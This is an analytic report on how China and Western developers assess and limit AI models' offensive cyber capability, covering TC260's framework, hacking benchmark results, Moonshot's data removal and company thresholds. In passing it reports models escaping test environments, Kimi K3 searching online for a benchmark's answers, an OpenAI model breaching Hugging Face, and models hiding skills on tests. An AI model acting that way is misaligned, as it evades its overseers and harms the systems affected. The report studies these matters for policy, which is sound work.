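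In its box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. If a model can hide its hacking skill, a low score on a hacking test is poor evidence that the model is safe. TC260 was evidently following the debate about how to measure dangerous abilities, even though it presents unexpected behaviour as a problem of control.

### Tests, thresholds and release

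The framework's opening principles and its entries on cyberattack include no test of offensive capability, no capability threshold and no condition for releasing a model. Such requirements could appear in section 3.2 on countermeasures, the guidelines for developers or Appendix 1 on grading. The text of those parts could not be found, so it is unclear whether version 3.0 requires anyone to measure what a model could do for an attacker.

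The principles keep version 2.0's grading by use, intelligence and scale, and call for protections that match the grade. The grade depends on how these factors combine. For example, a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but has only two hundred users would get a low grade if wide use weighs heavily, but a high one if a high score on intelligence is enough by itself and intelligence includes hacking skill.

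Official commentary puts testing near the centre of the new version but is vague about what would be tested. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the framework's priorities, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes testing that continues throughout a system's life and changes as the technology develops. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. The tests could cover offensive capability, but they could equally just add more questions about forbidden content.

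Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the regulator's data and technology centre, was more specific in the same report. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. The first two concern the security of AI systems. Guardrail tests are harder to classify because they could include requests for malware, which would show whether a model would help an attacker. But such tests would evaluate the model's safeguards without measuring its full ability.

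Wang's list weakens the case that version 3.0 is a turn towards testing models for attack capability. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, lists his centre and Li's academy among the bodies that TC260 brought in to draft the framework. Yet in the week of its release, Wang named three missing tests and did not include one for attack capability, the test that the new category most obviously needs. However, he was discussing gaps in compliance testing, and companies can only comply with rules that already exist. He may have thought tests of offensive capability belonged elsewhere, for example with the security services.

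Like its predecessors, the framework is only guidance. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it still serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing companies. Companies that adopt it may also win users' trust. His point about regulators has some force, because an official reviewing a public AI service before launch could cite the framework and ask how the provider had dealt with autonomous attack. But the national standard that supports the review has no test of hacking ability, so the provider could answer with only a written policy.

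To change that, TC260 would have to turn the new category into a standard. Its working group on AI safety, WG9, is responsible for proposing a structured system of AI safety standards, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. When the newsletter reported on the group, version 2.0 had been out for months, but TC260 had not yet updated its first plan of standards to match. Another year could easily pass before the three entries on cyberattack appear in a document that companies have to follow.

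Standards for agents may come sooner. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a major Chinese standards body published a 90-page study of agent safety, which lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Framework 3.0 also has an appendix of about nine pages on managing agent risks. Developers who gave agents fewer permissions and monitored them more closely would also reduce the chance of an unprompted attack. These measures would do little against a criminal who runs an agent on his own machine, since he decides what permissions it has.

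Open-weight models widen this gap. Version 2.0 warned about criminals who retrain such models. TC260 now adds that users can remove, weaken or bypass their guardrails, and that nobody can repair every copy after release. In a longer transcript of Wen's interview, published on 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. If that description is complete, the duties fall on the people who download a model. Criminals will ignore those duties, whereas a test before release would apply to the developer while the weights were still private.

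### The minister's article

On 13 September, the day before the release, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI-enabled attack as a danger to the country in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that his article names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in both Chinese and English. Chen says they mark a point at which AI makes it much more efficient to discover software flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons.

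Chen lists six risks from AI, and cyberattack comes second. The first is political. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen accuses hostile forces of using generative AI to fabricate political rumours and spread harmful information cheaply. The other risks include espionage, foreign technology controls and the military use of AI. So even the head of an intelligence service ranks AI-enabled attack below the concern with content that shaped China's earlier rules.

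Chen's reasoning on cyberattack is close to the framework's first entry. He writes that some countries and organizations can quickly find many flaws, automatically link them into a route through a network and complete complex hacking tasks. This lowers the skill and cost needed for an attack and puts China's critical information infrastructure at risk. He sees cybersecurity entering a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

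He gives no example of either model being used against China. Like Western warnings, his case rests on what the models can do. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Since then, reports of software flaws have reached record levels, but attacks have not risen in proportion. Defenders may be benefiting first, attackers may be saving the flaws they find, or investigators may not have detected the attacks yet.

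Chen's article is evidence of official thinking because he is senior and the regulator published it in its own journal. But his ministry has an interest in stressing foreign threats, and he does not discuss China's own offensive operations. Beijing routinely denies conducting any, although Western researchers have attributed many to it. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude for an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several zero-day vulnerabilities in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. In that case, an American company had to restrain people who were apparently in China, which is the reverse of the threat Chen describes.

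His article also criticizes "closed-source ecosystems" along with export controls, and calls AI an international public good. Yet keeping a model closed is one of the main ways to keep its hacking capabilities from attackers. TC260 is more even-handed, faulting closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety mechanisms and open models because users can remove those mechanisms.

### Security firms and universities respond to Mythos

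Chinese security companies had reacted to Mythos months before Chen did. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that at an internet security conference in Beijing in June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 Group, compared Mythos to an atomic weapon for the digital age. He said it could find flaws in code, work out how to exploit them and build the tools for an attack. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so Chinese institutions could not simply buy it, and Zhou wanted them to build equivalents.

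Security firms presented two agents of their own. TuLongFeng automates the search for software flaws and simulates break-ins, while YiTianZhen monitors a network, isolates attacks and neutralizes them. A bank could use TuLongFeng to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but an attacker who obtained the agent could use it against the bank. Technology companies and state-backed bodies also launched an initiative called Rock Shield to make domestic software platforms work together and strengthen the supply chain.

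Universities concentrated on training people. Xidian University formed an alliance of eight universities and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and the security firm QiAnXin. The alliance opened the Qinling range, a cyber range for simulating network warfare and testing technical tools. A team at Xidian also released XuanZhi, a model for cryptography research, intended to help engineers close gaps in important networks.

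ChinaTechNews describes these efforts in the language of an arms race and attributes intentions to Chinese military planners without naming any. Its reports of the products and the alliance are more credible than its claims about motives. Zhou also has a commercial interest in raising alarm, because his company sells protection against attacks. Still, the efforts show that Chinese specialists took AI-enabled attack seriously well before the framework gave it a separate category. They responded by acquiring the same capabilities for Chinese use. A framework meant to limit dangerous capabilities would have to restrict some of the tools these firms were showing to customers.

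### Foreign models and Chinese ones

The response to Mythos shows that the claim that China now treats AI-enabled attack as a risk in its own right is ambiguous. A government can fear that attackers might use foreign models against its power grid without wanting to limit the use of its own models against other countries. Chen's article and Zhou's speech are evidence only of the fear of foreign models. Better defences and stronger Chinese models would address that fear, and neither requires Chinese developers to limit or withhold their models.

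Framework 3.0 goes further, because its entries make no distinction by nationality. A Chinese AI agent would fit the third entry if it broke into a database to finish a report or attacked a hospital abroad. The framework also addresses developers and providers in China, which the regulator has power over, unlike Anthropic.

Some Chinese scholars have directly examined how to prevent misuse at home. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, examines how terrorists, criminal networks and other non-state groups might misuse advanced AI. One chapter covers domestic ways to reduce the risk, and another discusses whether China and the United States could contain it. This problem differs from Chen's because a criminal gang could use a Chinese model as readily as an American one. The report came out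 in March, six months before the framework, but its writers are academics and do not set policy.

Other parts of the government have paid the subject less attention. AI Safety in China reports that an official white paper on arms control, published before Framework 3.0, covered the risk that AI could help people misuse chemicals but not AI-enabled cyberattack. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Mythos the government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but was still undecided about it. The order of events suggests that American models helped make cyberattack a more prominent concern. Reports of agents escaping their test environments probably did too, since TC260 discusses them at such length.

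At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has begun to limit its own model, Kimi. On 29 October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that "Kimi curbs cyber offense". A company can take such a step for its own reasons, including its reputation abroad. The evidence of a change in policy would be stronger if the regulator asked Moonshot's competitors to do the same and checked whether they had.

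## How Chinese laboratories test offensive capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests how well AI models can hack, although China's national standard for chatbots does not call for such a test. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports results for 18 models from Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI in the West. A February 2026 update used newer models and harder targets.

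The tests apply a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI for managing extreme risks from advanced AI. Cyberattack is one of seven dangers in the July 2025 report. The others include biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and AI that copies itself to other machines.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

To work out how AI might contribute to a disaster, the laboratory asks where someone would use the model (the deployment environment), who or what would do the harm (the threat source), and what the model would have to be able to do (the enabling capability). For cyberattack, one environment it describes is a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, with more than fifty nodes that relies on published or traded information about software flaws. Another is a secret state operation run from a shielded safe house with a private stock of zero-day vulnerabilities. A model that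 can exploit published flaws but cannot find new ones would help the botnet's owner a great deal but add little to the state operation.

The framework's red lines mark intolerable outcomes. Its yellow lines are early warnings, each tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen protections and control how the model is deployed. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has been reduced.

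An AI system crosses the red line for cyberattack if it can cause real-world destruction by hacking. The laboratory sets no threshold score for this line because it considers existing tests too unrealistic. It wants trials in detailed simulations of critical infrastructure, with security experts making the final judgement. A model crosses the yellow line by solving more than 40% of CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, or by scoring more than 50% on PACEbench, a set of more complete attacks that the laboratory put together itself.

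The laboratory expresses these limits as "safety scores" of 0.6 and 0.5, where a safety score is one minus the model's hacking score. The name is misleading because the tests measure capability, not safeguards. A model that is good at hacking gets a low safety score even if it would refuse every criminal request.

### The tests of July 2025

The laboratory divides the danger from AI-enabled attack into uplift and autonomy, a division it credits to Google. Its "uplift" includes both capability uplift and throughput uplift, which Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish. Like them, the laboratory considers existing tests too narrow, and it calls the results "toy attacks".

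To test uplift, the laboratory used the forty CyBench tasks, which come from four professional hacking competitions and include code-breaking, web security and taking programs apart to see how they work. It ran them with Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. Each model worked in an isolated environment with a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It had internet access and one run at each task, with up to thirty messages and three answers per run.

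DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving ten of the forty tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini solved nine each. The fastest human team had finished all but two of the tasks that any model solved within 11 minutes, and the other two had taken people 42 and 132 minutes.

A model's security knowledge was a poor indicator of whether it could break into systems. Meta's smallest Llama model answered 83% of the questions correctly on one test of security knowledge but solved none of the forty tasks. Results also depended on how a model was run. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved two tasks with step-by-step reasoning switched off and seven with it on.

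These tasks measure uplift only indirectly, because each model worked alone. A model that solves few tasks by itself could still be good at helping a beginner who gets stuck.

To test autonomy, the laboratory built 15 environments. In nine of them, the model had to exploit a published flaw. Between 28% and 86% of human users on a Chinese training site had successfully exploited the same flaws. Three other environments had several machines, another required the model to break into one machine to reach the next, and the last two had a firewall that inspected incoming traffic. The model could take up to 150 steps and had five tries at each environment.

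The table shows every model that scored above zero on PACEbench. The other nine, all open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, scored nothing.

| Model | Developer | CyBench | PACEbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 22.5% | 41.7% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 22.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.5% | 16.7% |
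| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Yellow line | | Above 40% | Above 50% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on CyBench's capture-the-flag tasks but sixth on the fuller attacks, so an evaluator who ran only CyBench would have picked the wrong model as the most worrying. The laboratory concludes that skill in autonomous attack doesn't follow directly from general ability.

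No model completed the chained attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B got into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next part of the network. A few models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got past a badly configured firewall whose rules mishandled capital letters, but none got past a well-maintained one.

The laboratory's explanation for the failures on networks with several machines is less convincing. It argues that the models wasted time investigating harmless machines, which had no known flaw. However, every model still failed after the testers removed the harmless machines from one network, leaving four flawed ones. One of the four had a flaw that almost no model could exploit, even when that machine was tested on its own. If passing required breaking into all four, that machine alone would explain the failures.

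The laboratory put all 18 models in the green zone for cyberattack, but this result should be treated with caution. The laboratory proposed the yellow line based on these same results, so it already knew that every model fell below it. It also gave each model only one short run at each capture-the-flag task. According to NIST, the American center CAISI later measured a score of 35.5% on CyBench for the same release of DeepSeek-R1 that had scored 25% in Shanghai. The higher score is still below the yellow line but much closer to it. The tests also left out malware writing and advanced social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, which is how many attacks begin.

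The laboratory acknowledges that the thresholds are preliminary and that it cannot rule out that frontier models have already crossed the yellow line. It therefore advises developers to add protections as their models approach that line.

### Harder targets in version 1.5

The February 2026 update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expands PACEbench from 15 environments to 32. In many hacking tests every target has a flaw, so the model doesn't have to work out which ones are vulnerable. Liu and colleagues call this a "presumption of guilt" and argue that it makes models look more dangerous than they are. A real attacker scanning a company's network doesn't know in advance which computers have not been updated.

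PACEbench now has 32 environments, divided into four scenarios. Seventeen environments have one machine with one published flaw. Seven have several machines, usually a mixture of flawed and harmless ones. Five are chains in which the attacker has to break into an outer machine to reach those behind it. In the last three, the flawed machine is behind an up-to-date firewall of a kind that companies use. The maximum score is 1, with the single-flaw and firewall scenarios each counting for 20% and the other two for 30% each.

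| Model | Developer | Single flaw | Several machines | Chain | Firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
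| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Six of the ten models are Chinese, including one proprietary model each from Alibaba and ByteDance. The laboratory therefore tested the hacking ability of its own country's leading products and published their scores by name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, exploiting ten of the 17 single flaws. Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model, exploited six and matched Claude on the chains.

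Liu and colleagues report that no model completed a chain, so the small scores in that column evidently reflect partial progress. Their finding is now out of date. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers a British and American test from July, five months later.

The firewall results are unreliable because the text of the update contradicts its table. According to the text, no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the table lists one success for each of three models and includes it in their totals. Without that success, Claude's total would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27 and MiniMax's from 0.153 to about 0.09. The laboratory's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, states in one place that every model failed and in another that only models with reasoning capabilities succeeded, although it classes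 MiniMax-M2.1, one of the three, as a standard model. The discrepancy matters because many companies rely on such firewalls to protect software they have not yet fixed.

Grok 4 exploited one flaw out of 17, far fewer than much smaller models did. It may have been bad at this work, refused to attack, or had trouble with the testers' tools. Liu and colleagues do not say which, so the result is poor evidence of the model's ability.

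Claude Sonnet 4.5's total of 0.335 is lower than the 41.7% that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in 2025, but the totals are not comparable because the new version of the test has more chains, better firewalls and different scoring weights. For the same reason, the laboratory cannot simply carry over its yellow line of 50%, which it chose for an easier test. The new cyber chapter gives developers more information than the old one about what their models can do, but it assigns no zones, so developers cannot learn from it whether they should strengthen their protections.

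### Red team against blue team

Liu and colleagues also tested a way to use the same offensive skills for defence, in which one AI agent (the red team) attacks a piece of software and another (the blue team) repairs it. After each successful attack, the red team reports the faulty code and the steps to repeat the break-in. The blue team uses the report to find the fault, changes the code and restarts the software to check that it still works. Then the red team attacks again.

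In one example, a web page for cancelling orders passes whatever order number it receives straight to the database. An attacker can add a condition that is always true, which makes the database cancel every order. Deleting the page would stop the attack, but customers could no longer cancel their orders. The testers therefore counted a repair as successful only if it blocked the attack and left the service running.

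By the fifth round, the blue team succeeded in 90% of cases. The testers compared this with a group of agents that worked together on the repairs without an opponent. In that group, up to 60% of cases ended with the attack blocked but the service broken, compared with none when the agents competed. The competing agents also used about 18% less computing, measured by how much text the models processed, because the blue team could use the red team's reports to see where to look.

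Liu and colleagues present this as a way to harden AI systems, but their examples are ordinary web software, so the results concern using AI to secure other programs. The method also needs a capable attacker, so a developer that removed all hacking skill from its model would have to use a different model as the red team.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. It introduced the model on 23 October 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 4 November at the latest. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training data. It also removed cyber-related tasks from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot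 said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them and gave both versions an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

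Removing the hacking material had a limited effect. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3. The version that kept the material had gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and removing it took away only about a sixth of that gain.

The rest probably came from general improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. A model that learns to follow a long program and work out why it crashes also learns much of what it needs to crash it on purpose. Because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, the new model presumably kept whatever hacking ability Kimi K3 had.

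For an open-weight model, removing hacking material from the training data still has an advantage over refusals, which users can train away. Prompts cannot elicit a skill the model never learned, so an attacker would have to obtain hacking material and train the model on it. The 90.5% score gives some idea of what such training could achieve, although few criminals have Moonshot's computing power.

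Moonshot's aim is a kind of cyber commitment, but it is much looser than a capability threshold because it is relative to what others have already released and sets no level of skill that would be too dangerous. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved fewer, but would have solved more than V4.1-Flash without the cuts. By this standard, Moonshot could release a model that is better at hacking next year if DeepSeek did so first. If DeepSeek applied the same standard to a third company, each company could justify its releases by citing another's while the skills available to attackers kept rising.

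Moonshot had several reasons to show restraint. TechInformed reports that the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. In August, according to Constantin, the model escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. The White House had also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

### Whether a result can stop a release

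Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests have little regulatory force. Its reports only recommend what developers should do, and a developer whose model crossed the yellow line would have no legal duty under the framework to add protections. But the laboratory has ties to the state and helped draft TC260's 2024 standard for chatbots, so its researchers can bring their methods to the people who write the rules.

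The tests also came too late to affect a release. The laboratory chose from models that were already available when it finished its evaluations, on 10 July 2025 and 31 January 2026. By then, people had been using some of them for months, and anyone could have downloaded the open-weight ones. After a red result, a company could have withdrawn a model from its own service, but it could not have recalled the downloaded copies. No model reached even the yellow zone for cyberattack in 2025, so the framework's remedies for that risk have not been tested in practice.

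Moonshot comes closer to making a release depend on cyber risk, because it changed the model before publishing the weights. However, it had decided to remove the material as a precaution, and its published scores measure how well the removal worked, so they do not show that a higher score would have stopped the release. Moonshot also ran the test that produced the DeepSeek score, so that score doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested its own model this way before release.

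The Chinese government has proposed a rule that might make such tests necessary. Baptista reports that in mid-October 2026 China published draft export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware or changing its form, and restrict exporting AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If publishing weights that foreigners can download counts as an export, a developer would need to know whether its model falls under the ban, and testing the model's hacking ability would be an obvious way to find out. The controls would not stop criminals in China from using the same model.

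## How Western frameworks set limits on offensive capability

The main Western developers have set capability thresholds for themselves and promised to act when a model reaches one, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory can only advise developers on what to do when a model crosses a line the laboratory has drawn. The Western thresholds began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers have started to rely on them. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply theirs to the EU AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

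### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets formal thresholds for three dangers: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattack if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected company, or by automatically finding useful software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

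The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if, given only a goal such as stopping the cranes at a certain port, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse. It must also secure the model against theft, and guard against the model's misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

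In these capability evaluations, OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also try training the model further, as an attacker could. It treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find better ways to use the model.

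OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. Company leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI does not decide on a test score alone, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line is a fixed percentage.

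The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High threshold was vague and that its emphasis on automation could miss a model that greatly strengthened human hackers. It also called the Critical threshold "extremely high". One of OpenAI's models reached that threshold less than 17 months after the company published the framework.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. A recent incident had made such precautions more urgent. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios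 reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models, and a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

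OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, after Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. The company said its safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model for such attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses.

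Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. It never halted all development of Astra, and some training and testing continued in August under the new controls. However, the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company did not confirm the Critical rating until September. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides when the specification is adequate and the halt can end.

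OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it described the new safeguards in a series of blog posts. As of 28 September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The threshold did delay a product and restrict who could use the product's most dangerous functions, though the Hugging Face incident caused part of the delay.

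### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", each of which is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has identified. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so specialists work out how close it is and how to respond. They usually add protections, but they can also move the alert threshold if they judge the model to be far from dangerous.

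Cyberattack has a critical level of this kind. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced lower "tracked" levels for less severe risks, but applied them only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to risks from AI research and misaligned models. A model that helped attackers significantly, though not enough to cause severe harm, would therefore not cross any formal cyber threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it also applies protections before models reach critical levels, as part of its normal development.

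Once a model reaches the critical level for cyberattack, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it outside the company. It supports its judgement that the risk is acceptable with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It must also secure the weights, but it can accept less than its recommended level of security if it considers the existing protection adequate. Unlike OpenAI's rule for Critical models, Google DeepMind's does not require it to halt development.

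The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds of its member companies as they stood in January 2026. The table paraphrases those of five members.

| Developer | Ability that counts | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Finding new, valuable flaws and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled attacker |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
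| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Not specified |
| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected corporate network; exploiting critical zero-days; widespread fraud | The first two are automated |
| Microsoft, High | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Someone with low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Exploiting major flaws, or new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled person for the flaws, a well-resourced expert for the strategies |

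Google DeepMind's wording is hard to test because it defines an ability by its consequences. A tester can count the flaws a model exploits, but has to estimate how much extra damage attackers would then do. Meta's wording is easier to test because engineers can build a network with up-to-date software and strong logins and see whether a model gets in.

Anthropic's commitment on cyber operations was weaker than it appears in the table. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in January listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but it did not specify those safeguards. Anthropic therefore committed to monitoring and testing for cyber operations, while it set a formal threshold for biological weapons. The January wording does not establish what the policy required in December. Anthropic restricted access to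 Claude Mythos in 2026, so a company can hold back a model's hacking ability even if its policy sets no firm limit on it.

Microsoft has four formal tiers for offensive cyber capability. At Low, a model can answer questions about cyber threats but cannot meaningfully plan an attack. At Medium, it helps an unskilled person with simple phishing. The table describes the two upper tiers. Tiers like these let a developer add protections well before a model becomes intolerably dangerous.

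### What the companies agree on

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all the companies above and OpenAI, finds that their cyber thresholds mostly concern two abilities. The first, capability uplift, is helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The second, autonomous attack, is carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as a major increase in danger.

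The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on computing power and limits on risk. Regulators could easily limit the computing power used to train a model, but more computing power does not always make a model more dangerous. Limiting the probability and size of the damage would address the danger directly, but nobody can estimate those figures reliably. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and it indicates risk better than computing power does.

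Measuring uplift still requires judgement, because companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining these words. If beginners complete three hacking tasks out of ten with a search engine and five with a chatbot, one developer could call the difference significant and restrict the model, while another could call it modest and release it. The Forum acknowledges that this makes companies' results hard to compare and suggests that they adopt a shared definition. It also sees little agreement about what counts as a well-defended target.

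The focus on beginners also leaves most companies without a threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as state hackers, although the Forum recognizes that these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical tier is an exception. A model could double the productivity of an intelligence agency's hackers yet cross few of the industry's thresholds if it did little for beginners and could not work alone. This is close to the danger that China's minister of state security described.

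The Forum recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence, since no single test can show that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers should test whether the model helps with planning an attack, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target from start to finish, and compare it with other available resources in each case. The Forum does not specify which combination of results would be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

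### Cyber offence in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and Californian law, defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether by lowering the barriers for newcomers or by increasing the damage attackers can do. The second of these includes helping experts, which most company thresholds leave out.

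The Code requires developers to assess the risk but lets them set their own thresholds. OpenAI uses three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers what attackers could find publicly, or some technical help with known methods. Tier 2 closely resembles the High threshold in the company's older Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI (2026) calls that framework the foundation of its approach.

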